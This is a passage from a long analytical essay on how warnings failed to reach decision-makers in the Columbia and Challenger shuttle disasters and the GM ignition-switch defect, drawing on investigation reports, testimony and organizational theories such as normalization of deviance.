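Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of foam roughly two feet long from its fuel tank hit the underside of the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour, according to NASA (2011). It struck near the reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC) panels, which protect the wing's front edge from the heat of re-entry. Tiles protect the surface behind the panels.

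NASA's photo analysts noticed the strike on film the morning after launch. They had never seen such a large piece of foam hit a shuttle so late in its ascent, but no camera showed the damage. One lost track of the shuttle, another was out of focus, and the third showed only the top of the wing. The military could photograph a shuttle in orbit, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes three separate attempts to get it to photograph Columbia.

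| Date | Who asked whom | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| January 17 | Bob Page, head of the photo analysts, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle program manager | Hale agreed to look into it and called a Defense Department representative on January 22 |
| January 21 | Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, asked Lambert Austin, NASA's head of shuttle systems integration | Austin called a Defense Department office, but described the call as information gathering |
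| January 21 | Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, e-mailed Paul Shack, manager of the shuttle engineering office | Shack replied the next day that the program was not asking for outside pictures |

Rocha was writing for the Debris Assessment Team, the NASA and contractor engineers analyzing the strike, all of whom wanted the pictures. In his e-mail, he asked whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help and warned that without better images their answers might range from acceptable to "horrible".

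On the morning of January 22, the military began working out which of its cameras could take the pictures. Austin told Linda Ham what he and Hale had started. Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, the group in charge of the flight. She asked several senior managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures, and they all said no. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it.

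The engineers thought the cancellation was a final answer to Rocha's e-mail, but it was partly a response to the request Page had started five days earlier. A contractor's manager had told Pam Madera, who led the team with Rocha, that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked team members what that meant, most of them shrugged. The team needed pictures to assess the damage, but had to show that it was serious before NASA would seek any.

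That afternoon Rocha wrote another e-mail, in which he called the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", warned of "potentially grave hazards", and cited the posters around NASA telling staff to say so if something wasn't safe. He printed the e-mail and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. He later said that he did not want to jump the chain of command and that, having raised the matter with Shack, he would defer to management.

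The next day Barbara Conte, who worked in mission operations, offered to try to get the pictures through her own department. Rocha declined because he thought that the program's managers would have to agree and that he couldn't persuade them without definitive data. Conte and a colleague took his concern to a flight director anyway, who made inquiries and called it "a dead issue". At a meeting the same afternoon, the Debris Assessment Team considered adding a slide about the pictures to its presentation but dropped the idea.

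### An estimate outside the tested range

Without pictures, the engineers had to calculate the damage. They used Crater, an equation that predicts how deeply a projectile will cut into a heat-shield tile. For projectiles of the same shape, density and speed, the predicted depth is proportional to their width. Engineers had tested Crater on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, mostly to predict damage from bits of ice. The foam's speed and density were within Crater's limits, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board estimated the piece at about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the volume of the largest test piece. The engineer who ran the program had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it here.

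Crater predicted a cut deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the aluminum underneath. The team discounted this result because Crater had overestimated the damage from small projectiles in tests and did not account for the tile's tougher bottom layer. They assumed that an equation that overestimated damage at 3 cubic inches would also do so at 1,200, which nobody had tested.

For the RCC panels, the team had a similar equation from 1984, calibrated with ice. It predicted that ice would penetrate the panels at angles above 15 degrees. In one of the team's scenarios, the foam hit the panels at 21 degrees, but the engineers judged that foam would not penetrate because it is less dense than ice. Some of them were uneasy about this, but they did no further analysis of the panels, and a breach there destroyed the shuttle.

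The reassuring conclusion came from the engineers as well as the managers. On January 24 the team reported that its analysis did not show a danger to the flight, but stressed how uncertain the analysis was. Two days later, after talking to the Boeing analysts, Rocha himself wrote that there was no "safety of flight" issue. Most of the engineers still wanted the pictures. Their risk finding was mainly that nobody knew how bad the damage was, which is easily lost in a summary.

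### How the managers asked

The foam first came up at a Mission Management Team meeting on January 21, after the shuttle's excess weight, a leaking water separator and a jammed camera. Ham said the strike hardly mattered for the current mission, "because there is not much we can do about it". She was more interested in why NASA had thought it safe to keep flying after foam came off during a mission three months earlier, because the next launch depended on the same reasoning. When she read that reasoning later in the morning, she told her boss it "was lousy then and still is".

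The next day, about an hour after the cancellation, she asked Austin and another manager whether they could say that foam was too light to endanger a shuttle. That afternoon Austin answered "NO". He wrote that foam damage could lead to structural failure during re-entry, and he listed the RCC panels among the most critical areas. Calvin Schomburg, whom the managers trusted, was an expert on tiles but not on RCC. He agreed that a large enough piece could burn a hole through the shuttle's skin and kill the crew, but he expected only a gouge across two or three tiles.

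On January 24 the Debris Assessment Team briefed Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room, in front of a crowd that spilled into the hallway. An hour later McCormack summarized the briefing for Ham's team from memory or notes, without the charts. He said there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the foam's size, angle and point of impact. Ham asked whether no burn-through meant no catastrophic damage, and then whether this would be "a turnaround issue only", meaning a repair between flights. McCormack agreed both times. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes did not mention the foam.

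Leading questions like Ham's are easy to agree with. If she had asked what would have to be wrong for the wing to burn through, McCormack would have had to discuss Crater's limits and the missing pictures. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA normally required proof that it was safe.

### What was silence and what was not

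Morrison and See list Columbia with Enron and the GM ignition switch as cases in which people knew of serious problems but "failed to speak up". This is wrong about Page, White and Rocha in the first week, when they believed there might be a danger and said so. Their requests failed on the way up, so by the definitions used here this was mainly a failure of escalation.

Page's request for pictures shows how a warning can go unheeded without anyone refusing it. The day after launch, he asked Hale, a manager with a security clearance who knew how to get military pictures. Hale agreed to explore the request but did not call the Defense Department until five days later. NASA concluded after the accident that, with round-the-clock work, it could have launched the shuttle Atlantis by February 10, while the filters that kept Columbia's air breathable would have lasted until February 15. A rescue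 would have required managers to be certain of the damage before January 22, the flight's seventh day. Ham stopped the effort to get pictures and Rocha wrote his unsent e-mail that day, so even a successful protest might have come too late. Page's request came early enough, but in its rescue scenario NASA assumed that the pictures would be inconclusive and that astronauts would have to go outside to inspect the wing.

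Rocha's request was also weaker because it went to the engineering department, which did not run the flight. Program managers took it for an engineer's wish rather than an urgent mission need. Burris et al. (2022) found that whom people tell about their ideas for improvement at work affects whether those ideas lead to anything. The Debris Assessment Team had sent the request to engineering partly because nobody on the Mission Management Team was directing its work.

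There was also real silence, most of it after the cancellation. Rocha's unsent e-mail is the best-known example, although NASA's managers already had most of its technical content. He had asked for pictures the day before, and that same morning he had written to his superiors that the possibilities ranged from minimal damage to "horrible" outcomes. He withheld his opinion that their decision was irresponsible. Rocha both spoke up and held back within a few hours, which fits the finding of Sherf and colleagues that the two are not opposites.

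His reasons only partly fit the theory of organizational silence. He deferred to the chain of command, which is not quite fear. He also turned down Conte's offer because the managers had already decided, which is much closer to futility. Other members of the Debris Assessment Team told investigators that they expected ridicule from their peers and managers if they pressed the point. When Boeing analysts asked Schomburg why they were working so hard on damage that managers considered minor, he replied that they were new and would learn from the exercise.

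A clearer case of silence occurred at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia. Robert Daugherty, a landing-gear specialist, worried that heat might get into the wheel well and flatten the tires. He arranged after-hours simulations, which showed that landing with two flat tires would be survivable but very serious. He sent the more favorable results to a wide group of engineers, but gave the worst scenario only to his managers and a few others. None of them took it to the Mission Management Team. On January 28 he asked a colleague by e-mail whether people were just "crossing their fingers and hoping for the best".

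The theory explains NASA's shuttle managers less well than it explains the staff. The managers did have the habits it describes. They did not seek out dissent, and they asked who wanted the pictures before asking why. But there is little sign that fear of criticism caused these habits. Ham readily called her own program's reasoning lousy. After many flights on which foam had come off without disaster, she and her colleagues seem to have been confident that foam could not bring down a shuttle.

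### The case for suppression

Some of the record looks worse than overconfidence. Ham ended an effort that would have produced evidence about the wing. The officer who cancelled the request told the military that NASA had found its own resources, but NASA never took any pictures. The next day a NASA liaison asked the military to insist on official channels in future, so that such requests did not "spin the community up" about unconfirmed problems. A flight director emailed Columbia's commander and pilot that the strike was "not even worth mentioning" except that a reporter might ask about it, and that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". The Los Angeles Times' *E-Mail to Columbia Discounted Danger* pointed out that the email did not reflect the serious misgivings of some NASA experts.

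Managers also had a motive to avoid a finding that foam endangered the shuttle, because it would have delayed the next flight and probably the rest of the schedule. NASA had promised to launch a key section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and headquarters had sent managers a screen saver that counted down to that date.

Whether this was deliberate suppression depends first on what Ham knew. CBS News, citing The New York Times, reported that Ham, NASA's mission manager, had not known of the three requests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's account was less favorable: Austin told Ham about his and Hale's inquiries and probably mentioned White's call too. Ham said publicly that she did not know the Debris Assessment Team wanted pictures. Nothing in the record directly contradicts her, but she could have found out by asking.

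It is even harder to show that Ham meant to keep anyone ignorant. The photo analysts had e-mailed a video of the strike to hundreds of people, mission control had sent it to the crew, and reporters were already asking about it. Ham also arranged for photographs of the tank and the foam to reach analysts quickly after landing, which she would have had little reason to do if she were hiding a danger. That arrangement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the damage would have been visible on the runway anyway.

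The legal test for wilful blindness leads to a similar result. Cancelling the pictures was deliberate and prevented Ham from learning the truth. But the test also requires that she believed serious damage was highly probable, and everything she wrote and said suggests the opposite. Recklessness is a more plausible charge, at least from the afternoon of January 22, when Austin told her plainly by e-mail that foam could destroy a shuttle. She could have asked for the pictures again and did not. In her defense, the expert she relied on had said that this piece would only gouge the tiles, and two days later the engineers' own analysis found no danger to the flight.

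According to notes that investigators obtained, Ham said that NASA was no longer pursuing the pictures because "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it". This remark points to a decision that the pictures would be useless, rather than to concealment. If that was her reason, she made the decision without checking whether anything could be done, and NASA's later study of the rescue options suggests that she may have been mistaken.

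### Why the investigators blamed the organization

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned against concluding that replacing the people involved would solve NASA's problems, because organizations influence people's choices in ways they may not notice. The Board had several reasons for looking beyond Ham.

One mission earlier, a formal review had accepted that it was safe to fly with foam losses. Many of the people who handled the Columbia strike had taken part in that review, so treating foam as a danger would have meant contradicting a judgment they had just helped to make. The Debris Assessment Team lacked the official status that would have given it a defined role and a responsible manager. The Mission Management Team met five times in sixteen days, though the rules required daily meetings. Managers dismissed the likely pictures from military cameras as too blurry to help, even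 though nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know what those cameras could see.

NASA's safety staff were supposed to provide a second route for warnings. They attended the meetings but did not challenge the analysis. When a headquarters safety manager raised the pictures with Bryan O'Connor, the agency's top safety official, O'Connor deferred to the shuttle program.

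The Columbia investigators wrote that some managers had failed in their duty to do whatever they could to keep the crew safe. They also rejected the managers' complaint that engineers with concerns should have come forward, because leaders have a corresponding and perhaps greater duty to make that possible. If the managers had not heard the engineers, it was partly because they had not asked or listened.

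The best evidence for an organizational explanation dates from January 29, a week after the cancellation, when William Readdy, the head of human space flight at headquarters, discussed an offer of military pictures. He was willing to accept it, but only at low priority, because the Mission Management Team had already concluded that the foam posed no danger. The military took no pictures. Ham's cancellation cannot explain this, because a more senior official could still have accepted the offer. The lack of pictures makes sense if nobody at any level of the organization thought the question urgent. But an organizational explanation does not explain as well why Ham spent part of a morning asking who needed the pictures and never called the engineers studying the wing.

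## Normalization of deviance and the Challenger launch

Seventeen years before the foam strike on Columbia, NASA and Morton Thiokol had become just as confident about the rubber seals in Challenger's booster rockets, although the design did not allow for any damage to them. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan (1996) tried to explain how that confidence grew. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, lists three parts to her explanation: the normalization of deviance, structural secrecy and a "culture of production".

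### How a fault becomes normal

Normalization is a cycle. For a spacecraft, it runs roughly like this:

1. After a flight, engineers find a fault that the design does not allow.
2. They analyze it, often carefully, and identify a cause.
3. They find a reason to call it acceptable, such as a safety margin from a laboratory test.
4. The next flight returns safely, which seems to confirm the reason.
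5. The fault now counts as expected, and only something worse will cause alarm.

None of these steps requires anyone to lie or even be lazy. The fourth is the weakest, because a safe flight is much poorer evidence of safety than it feels. A booster with a 1 in 25 chance of failing on each flight would still have a 38% chance of getting through 24 flights in a row, the number the shuttle had flown before Challenger's last launch. A perfect booster would always get through them, so 24 safe flights are only 2.7 times as likely with a perfect booster as with this dangerous one. NASA had at one point asserted that the rockets could fly every week for 100 years without incident, according to the Daily Herald's *40 years later, a new look at lessons from the Challenger disaster*.

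Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, called NASA's reasoning "a kind of Russian roulette", with each successful flight making the next seem safer. Vaughan rejected the comparison, writing in a passage that Aerossurance quotes that both engineering analysis and the successful missions had convinced people it was safe to fly. The engineers did a lot of analysis, but they had to keep revising it because the damage kept appearing in forms they had not predicted.

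### The O-rings from 1981 to 1985

Thiokol built each booster in steel segments, which crews stacked at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick and 37 feet around, sealed each joint between the stacked segments, called a *field joint*. The secondary ring backed up the primary. Putty was supposed to keep the burning gas away from both. Similar rings sealed the joint between the booster and its nozzle.

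In a 1977 test, before the shuttle had flown, pressure bent the field joint open, although Thiokol had expected it to close. Thiokol did not believe that the opening would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the boosters, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He also drafted two memos saying so, which his branch chief signed, but the Commission found no reply to either.

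The second shuttle flight, in November 1981, came back with a primary ring that hot gas had eroded to a depth of 0.053 inch. This was the deepest erosion that anyone ever found on a primary ring in a field joint, yet the next flight's readiness reviews did not consider it. From 1984 the reviews did discuss the damage, and the cycle becomes easy to follow:

| Flight | What engineers found | How they explained it | What NASA then accepted |
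|---|---|---|---|
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Jets of gas had come through holes in the putty, and could erode at most 0.090 inch | Some erosion on future flights |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Soot beyond the primary rings in both boosters, and the first heat damage to a secondary ring | Extreme cold in Florida had made leakage more likely | The same behavior on the next flight |
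| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary nozzle ring that had eroded 0.171 inch and never sealed, and erosion of the secondary ring | A low-pressure leak check had missed a bad seal | More flights, with a higher-pressure check |

In 1984 the case for flying was that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inch and that a ring with a cut of 0.095 inch had sealed in the laboratory, a margin of only about 5%. Later tests raised the depth of cut at which a ring had sealed to 0.125 inch. Then the nozzle ring on 51-B eroded to nearly twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, said the maximum applied only to rings that had sealed, and this one had never sealed. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to him that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the field joint too.

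The leak check, in which crews blew air between the two rings before each flight, made matters worse. NASA raised the pressure of the check because putty could hide a bad seal at lower pressures, but the higher pressure also made holes in the putty through which hot gas could reach the rings. According to the Commission, the share of flights with nozzle damage rose from 12% to 88% as the pressure went from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The Commission also wrote that more than half of all missions had field-joint damage after the pressure reached 200, but its own table lists such damage on only 6 of 15 (40%), compared with one of the first nine flights. Thiokol and NASA both knew about the side effect, and having a known cause probably made the damage seem less alarming.

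NASA also kept relying on a backup seal that it had officially ruled unreliable. In December 1982 it reclassified the field joint as a part whose single failure could destroy the shuttle, because the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had bent open. Managers at Marshall still believed the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases. In February 1985, a chart for NASA's top readiness review still listed "redundancy" as a reason to accept the damage.

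By that summer some of Thiokol's engineers no longer accepted it. On July 31, Roger Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, that the company had "mistakenly accepted" flying while it looked for a solution, and that a field joint failure could mean "loss of human life". Thiokol set up a task force. In October one of its members, Robert Ebeling, began a report with "HELP!" and complained of constant delays. He told other members that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the joint. When the Commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

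In December 1985 Brian Russell, another member of the task force, wrote a memo proposing that NASA mark the O-ring problem as closed, although the team was still working on a fix. He told the Commission he did it "because I was asked to". Mulloy said he had rejected the proposal. Staff still entered the problem as closed five days before Challenger's launch, so nobody prompted the reviewers to discuss it.

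### Structural secrecy and the pressure to fly

*Structural secrecy* is Vaughan's term for information lost through the division of labor, hierarchy and summarizing, without anyone meaning to hide it. The review after flight 51-C is an example. Thiokol sent its analysis to Marshall's shuttle projects office as an 18-page briefing, which noted that cold made leakage past the O-rings more likely. By the time it reached Level I, the top review, it had been cut to a single page. That page kept the conclusion that the risk was acceptable but left out temperature, the factor that mattered most when Challenger launched a year later.

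Normalization makes this kind of loss more likely. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager at Level II, told the Commission that each project had to log its flight anomalies and report them to his office. He said the booster project did not log O-ring erosion because it did not consider it an anomaly. His office therefore received no reports of the erosion, even though the reporting system was working as designed. Headquarters and Marshall also discussed the joints directly, bypassing Aldrich.

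Structural secrecy explains less about headquarters, which had most of the facts. On August 19, 1985, Marshall and Thiokol gave officials there a full history of the erosion and called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical". The Commission thought the briefing detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight. But Marshall and Thiokol, who knew the joint best, had also concluded in the briefing that it was safe to continue flying.

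Vaughan's "culture of production" refers to schedules and budgets, and to how people came to treat trade-offs between cost, schedule and safety as ordinary work, so that nobody had to order anyone to take a risk. In August 1985 Arnold Thompson, who supervised structural design at Thiokol, wrote that some of the good long-term solutions would take several years. NASA could ground the shuttle during that time or fly with the existing joint, and no manager proposed grounding it. Thompson also suggested a thicker O-ring as a quick improvement. He testified that one obstacle was a fear that workers would confuse two nearly identical sizes.

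Thiokol also had money at stake. Its $800 million contract was up for renewal in 1986 and set a $10 million penalty for any launch delay the boosters caused, according to Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026). Some commentators have suspected the White House of pressing for a launch before President Reagan's State of the Union address that evening, but nobody has proved it.

### The evening of January 27

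On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight. In a first call with Marshall's managers, at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time, they said they thought NASA should delay the launch until at least noon the next day. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects, understood this as a recommendation to delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions. Lovingood twice suggested bringing in Aldrich if Thiokol persisted.

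The main call began at 8:45 p.m., with 34 people at three sites. Boisjoly explained that cold hardens an O-ring, so that pushing it into a gap is like pushing in a brick instead of a sponge. He was mainly worried about timing. When a booster ignites, the joint starts to bend open, and Thiokol expected the secondary ring to seal reliably for only the first 0.17 seconds. If a stiff primary ring was still leaking after that, the secondary ring might no longer seal. Thiokol had tested how well a ring springs back as the metal moves away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

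Lund then recommended waiting until the O-rings reached 53°F, the lowest temperature on any previous flight. Marshall's managers challenged the evidence. Boisjoly could not quantify his concern, and someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the leak at 53°F had been far worse, leaving jet-black grease along a 110-degree arc of one joint.

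George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against it. By Ebeling's account, Mulloy said, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy told the Commission that he might have used some of those words, but that his point was reasonable, since Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights without it.

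Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president in charge of the boosters, had also said he could not recommend launching. He now asked for five minutes off the line, which became half an hour. Jerry Mason, the senior executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund changed his position.

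Lund later explained that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "the roles kind of switched", and he was trying to prove that the motor would fail but could not.

Thiokol's new case for launching rested mainly on two arguments. The first was that a primary ring could erode three times as much as in the previous worst case and still seal. This overstated the margin, because the figures of 0.125 and 0.053 inch give a ratio of only 2.4. It also didn't address the engineers' concern, since they were more worried about whether the ring would seal in time than about how much of it would erode. The second argument was that the secondary ring would be in position if the primary failed. This did address the timing, but it relied on a backup that NASA had stopped counting on in 1982.

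When Kilminster read out the new recommendation at about 11 p.m., Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. NASA's managers had not heard the half-hour argument in Utah. Russell, who was in the room there and opposed the launch, told Michigan Public that he feels most guilty about staying silent at that moment. Boisjoly testified that he had already had his say and that managers had a right to decide.

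Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz in person. He wrote in his memoir, quoted in the Daily Herald, that he refused to sign the recommendation. Kilminster signed it in Utah instead. Shortly before midnight, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich to discuss the booster recovery ships and the ice on the launch pad, but did not mention the O-rings. At 5 a.m. they told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and resolved it. Lucas was outside the launch chain and passed nothing on. The launch director did not hear of Thiokol's objections either.

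### Cold flights and warm flights

The engineers had better evidence than they managed to present. When the Commission compared all the earlier flights by joint temperature, it found O-ring damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

These counts need two corrections. One of the 20 warm flights lost its boosters at sea, so nobody could inspect them. The Commission also counted only field joints here, although its table lists many damaged nozzle joints.

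| Joint temperature | Flights inspected | Damage in a field joint | Damage in a field or nozzle joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 (100%) | 4 (100%) |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 (16%) | 10 (53%) |

If temperature made no difference to field joints, the seven flights with field-joint damage would include the four coldest of the 23 flights by chance only about once in 250 times. If nozzle joints are included, 14 flights had damage, and the same coincidence would happen about once in nine times. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on which joints one counts. There was good reason to concentrate on field joints even before the accident, because Boisjoly's memo had given them first priority six months earlier.

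The leak check does not seem to explain the pattern. All four cold flights came after NASA had raised the test pressure for field joints, but so did 11 warm flights, and only two of those 11 (18%) had field-joint damage.

On the night before the launch, the managers compared only the flights with field-joint damage, whose joint temperatures were 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Four of these flights were cold and three were warm, so temperature seemed hardly to matter. The comparison left out the 16 flights with undamaged field joints, all at 66°F or above. Including them shows that all four flights below 66°F had damage, compared with only three of the 19 warmer flights.

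The statistician Edward Tufte has argued that a chart of every flight would probably have changed the decision, though Aerossurance points out that it is unclear whether anyone had all the data in one place. The chart might also have had less effect than Tufte supposes, because the managers on the call had been accepting damage for years and none of the four cold flights had failed. It would have shown that damage was very likely at 31°F, the estimated joint temperature at launch, which would have been a reason to stop for anyone who still regarded any erosion as a fault. But Mulloy could have replied that damage was expected and that the rings had a margin.

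### Rule-breaking or a shared mistake

The Commission blamed a flawed decision process. It was troubled by a "propensity" of Marshall's management to contain serious problems and try to solve them internally. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging to accommodate a major customer. In the Commission's view, as *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, summarizes it, managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. That wording covers both possible suppression by managers who knew of the hazard and negligence by managers who did not.

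Vaughan had expected to find misconduct, but when she checked the three most controversial alleged violations against NASA's own procedures, all three complied. She told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that about halfway through a year of reading testimony she realized she had made "a tremendous mistake", and that the Commission had made one too. For example, it had treated NASA's waivers as casually setting requirements aside, when a waiver was a formal procedure with its own paperwork.

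Mulloy's explanation of why he did not tell Aldrich about the O-rings fits Vaughan's account. NASA had no launch rule about joint temperature, so nobody needed a waiver, and Thiokol had withdrawn its objection. In his view, this was a matter for the Level III project managers, and they had settled it.

The record fits Vaughan's account less well on another point. After flight 51-B, Mulloy placed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it six times in a row. NASA required managers to report such constraints to Level II, Aldrich's level, but the Commission found that officials there apparently never learned of this one. Mulloy seems to have broken the reporting rule, though he may have done so unknowingly, which would leave room for Vaughan's view that this was not misconduct. Even full compliance would be a weak defense, because the same manager could both impose a constraint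 and lift it.

Critics can also object that normalization cannot explain a launch that engineers spent an evening opposing, but Vaughan's theory can answer much of this objection. According to Aerossurance, the data Thiokol sent to NASA that night was the same data it had used to justify earlier launches. Boisjoly testified that he had taken his main chart, unchanged, from an earlier briefing on why it was safe to continue flying. He also had what he called a "comfort basis" for flying at temperatures within past experience. He too had accepted some erosion, which made it harder for him to explain why 53°F should be the limit.

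Normalization also helps to explain why the burden of proof moved. Once a group has formally accepted a risk, flying is the default, and whoever wants to stop has to justify the change. Something similar happened the next morning, in a case that Mulloy's personality cannot explain. Another contractor, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told Aldrich's team that it could not assure NASA that ice on the launch pad was harmless. The Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous and the ice irrelevant to the accident, but it noted that NASA again seemed to want proof that launching was unsafe.

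A harder objection is that the theory may excuse managers who had received a direct warning. Sincere confidence is a fair defense of what Mulloy said on the call, because he argued openly and Thiokol could answer him. It doesn't justify leaving the O-rings out of the later call to Aldrich if Mulloy did so to avoid another objection. Lovingood's advice to alert Aldrich makes the omission look worse. But Marshall asked Thiokol to put its recommendation in writing, and Mulloy told his own center's director about the dispute. Neither step would have helped keep the dispute secret. The evidence still supports a failure to escalate better than it supports suppression.

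The managers' conduct after the accident is much harder to defend. At the first public hearing, Lovingood said that Thiokol had recommended launching and did not mention that its engineers had objected. Four days later, in a closed session, Mulloy testified that "we all concluded" there was no problem with the temperatures. McDonald then told the Commission that Thiokol had originally advised against launching. According to Michigan Public, he recalled thinking that Mulloy's statement was true but "about as deceiving as anything I ever heard". Thiokol had also ordered its engineers not to speak publicly. Normalization can't explain this conduct, since the shuttle had already exploded. But the conduct is weak evidence of what the managers believed before the launch, because people who have made an honest mistake may also try to hide it.

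Foam loss on later shuttles repeated the cycle. NASA formally accepted the loss of foam in October 2002, the next shuttle returned safely, and managers then treated the strike on Columbia as a repair problem at worst. According to Columbia Magazine, a woman at a NASA lunch after the investigation told Vaughan in tears, "I can't believe we did this again". The cycle recurred with different managers and a different part of the shuttle, which is probably the best evidence that the cause lay in the organization. Vaughan helped write the Columbia report's chapters on organizational causes, so the report's agreement with her is weaker support for her view than an independent finding would be.

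Around the fortieth anniversary in January 2026, several participants looked back on the decision. Kilminster, now 91, told the Daily Herald that he had become comfortable with launching during the break in the call. He acknowledged pressure from NASA but would not say it had changed his mind. His account supports Vaughan's view that the managers were sincere, although he has an obvious reason to remember it that way. Russell, who has been telling the story at NASA centers since April 2025, put more weight on Thiokol's eagerness to please its customer. He also said the engineers had faced an impossible demand, because they could show that the risk was rising but could not name the temperature at which the joint would fail.

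Boisjoly had no regrets about that night. He said in 1987 that the engineers had been "talking to the people that had the power to stop the launch". Thiokol's managers did have that power, since Hardy had said he would not launch over their objection, but they made a bad decision after hearing the full warning. Aldrich could also have stopped the launch, but he never heard the warning.

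## Scattered knowledge and the General Motors ignition switch

The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch understood the danger and argued about it on a single telephone call. At General Motors, one engineer knew that an ignition switch was too weak, others knew that it made cars stall, and others knew that a car without power could not fire its airbags. Nobody at the company put these facts together for about ten years, until several people did in the spring of 2012. GM took another 20 months to tell its regulator.

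### A fault that GM treated as an inconvenience

A small plunger and spring inside the switch held the key in the Run position. GM's specification required at least 15 newton-centimeters of torque to turn the key from Run to Accessory, roughly the twist that a 300-gram weight exerts at the end of a 5-centimeter lever. The switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several other small cars needed less. A driver's knee could turn the key, and a heavy key ring made this more likely. The engine then stopped and the steering and brakes lost their power assistance, which made a crash more likely. The module that controlled the airbags also shut down, which left the driver with less protection in a crash.

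GM's engineers treated the stalls as a matter of customer convenience. They generally believed a driver could still steer a stalled car to the side of the road, according to a passage of Valukas's report that the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, quoted in a letter to him.

This classification kept the switch out of GM's recall process. Committees could weigh the cost of fixing an inconvenience and decide not to, and Valukas told the Senate that this was why they focused on cost. A suspected safety defect was supposed to go from a dedicated investigations group to a weekly review, then to further committees, and then to three vice presidents who could order a recall. GM also had to report safety defects, but not inconveniences, to its regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

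Even leaving aside the airbags, GM's view that stalls were not necessarily safety defects was hard to defend. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* pointed out that stalling had been the subject of more than 300 safety recalls, and that GM had lost a court case over whether losing power on the road was a safety defect. In March 2010 GM recalled Cobalts for a different fault that cut the power steering, and acknowledged that losing power steering was by itself a safety defect. A slipped ignition switch also cut the power steering. Nine days after that recall, a 29-year-old woman died in Georgia in a Cobalt whose switch had slipped into Accessory. In GM's favor, NHTSA had agreed with its view of stalls in 2005.

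### Who held which piece

The most detailed chronology is a 115-paragraph statement of facts that GM accepted as true in September 2015. It accompanies *Verified Complaint* (2015), by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. The statement identifies people by their jobs, but Valukas's report names the engineer in charge of the switch, Ray DeGiorgio.

| When | Who | What they knew | What came of it |
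|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Some GM employees | Turning the key to Accessory or Off would disable the airbags | The engineers who studied the stalls did not have this in mind |
| 2001–2002 | DeGiorgio | The switch was below its torque specification | He approved it for production |
| 2004–2005 | Engineers and committees reviewing the Cobalt | The key turned too easily and the car stalled | They rejected the fixes |
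| April 2006 | DeGiorgio | A new switch had more torque | He kept the old part number |
| 2007 | A Wisconsin police officer and Indiana University researchers | The key's position had probably disabled the airbags in a fatal crash | A GM lawyer sent the Indiana study to GM's investigators in July 2012 |
| 2007–2011 | A GM engineer who tracked crashes, and later GM's lawyers | The switch was in Accessory or Off in many crashes where airbags failed | The lawyers settled claims and asked for an investigation |
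| Spring 2012 | Investigators, their supervisors and a GM safety lawyer | The weak switch could disable the airbags | GM began its recall in February 2014 |

Delphi, which made the switch, repeatedly rated early versions "Not OK" for torque. In early 2002 it told DeGiorgio that correcting the torque might strain other parts of the switch, delay production and raise costs. He replied that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told Delphi to "maintain present course". A few weeks later he recommended the same switch for the Cobalt. According to Valukas, the people who later investigated the Cobalt did not learn until 2013 that he had approved a switch below specification.

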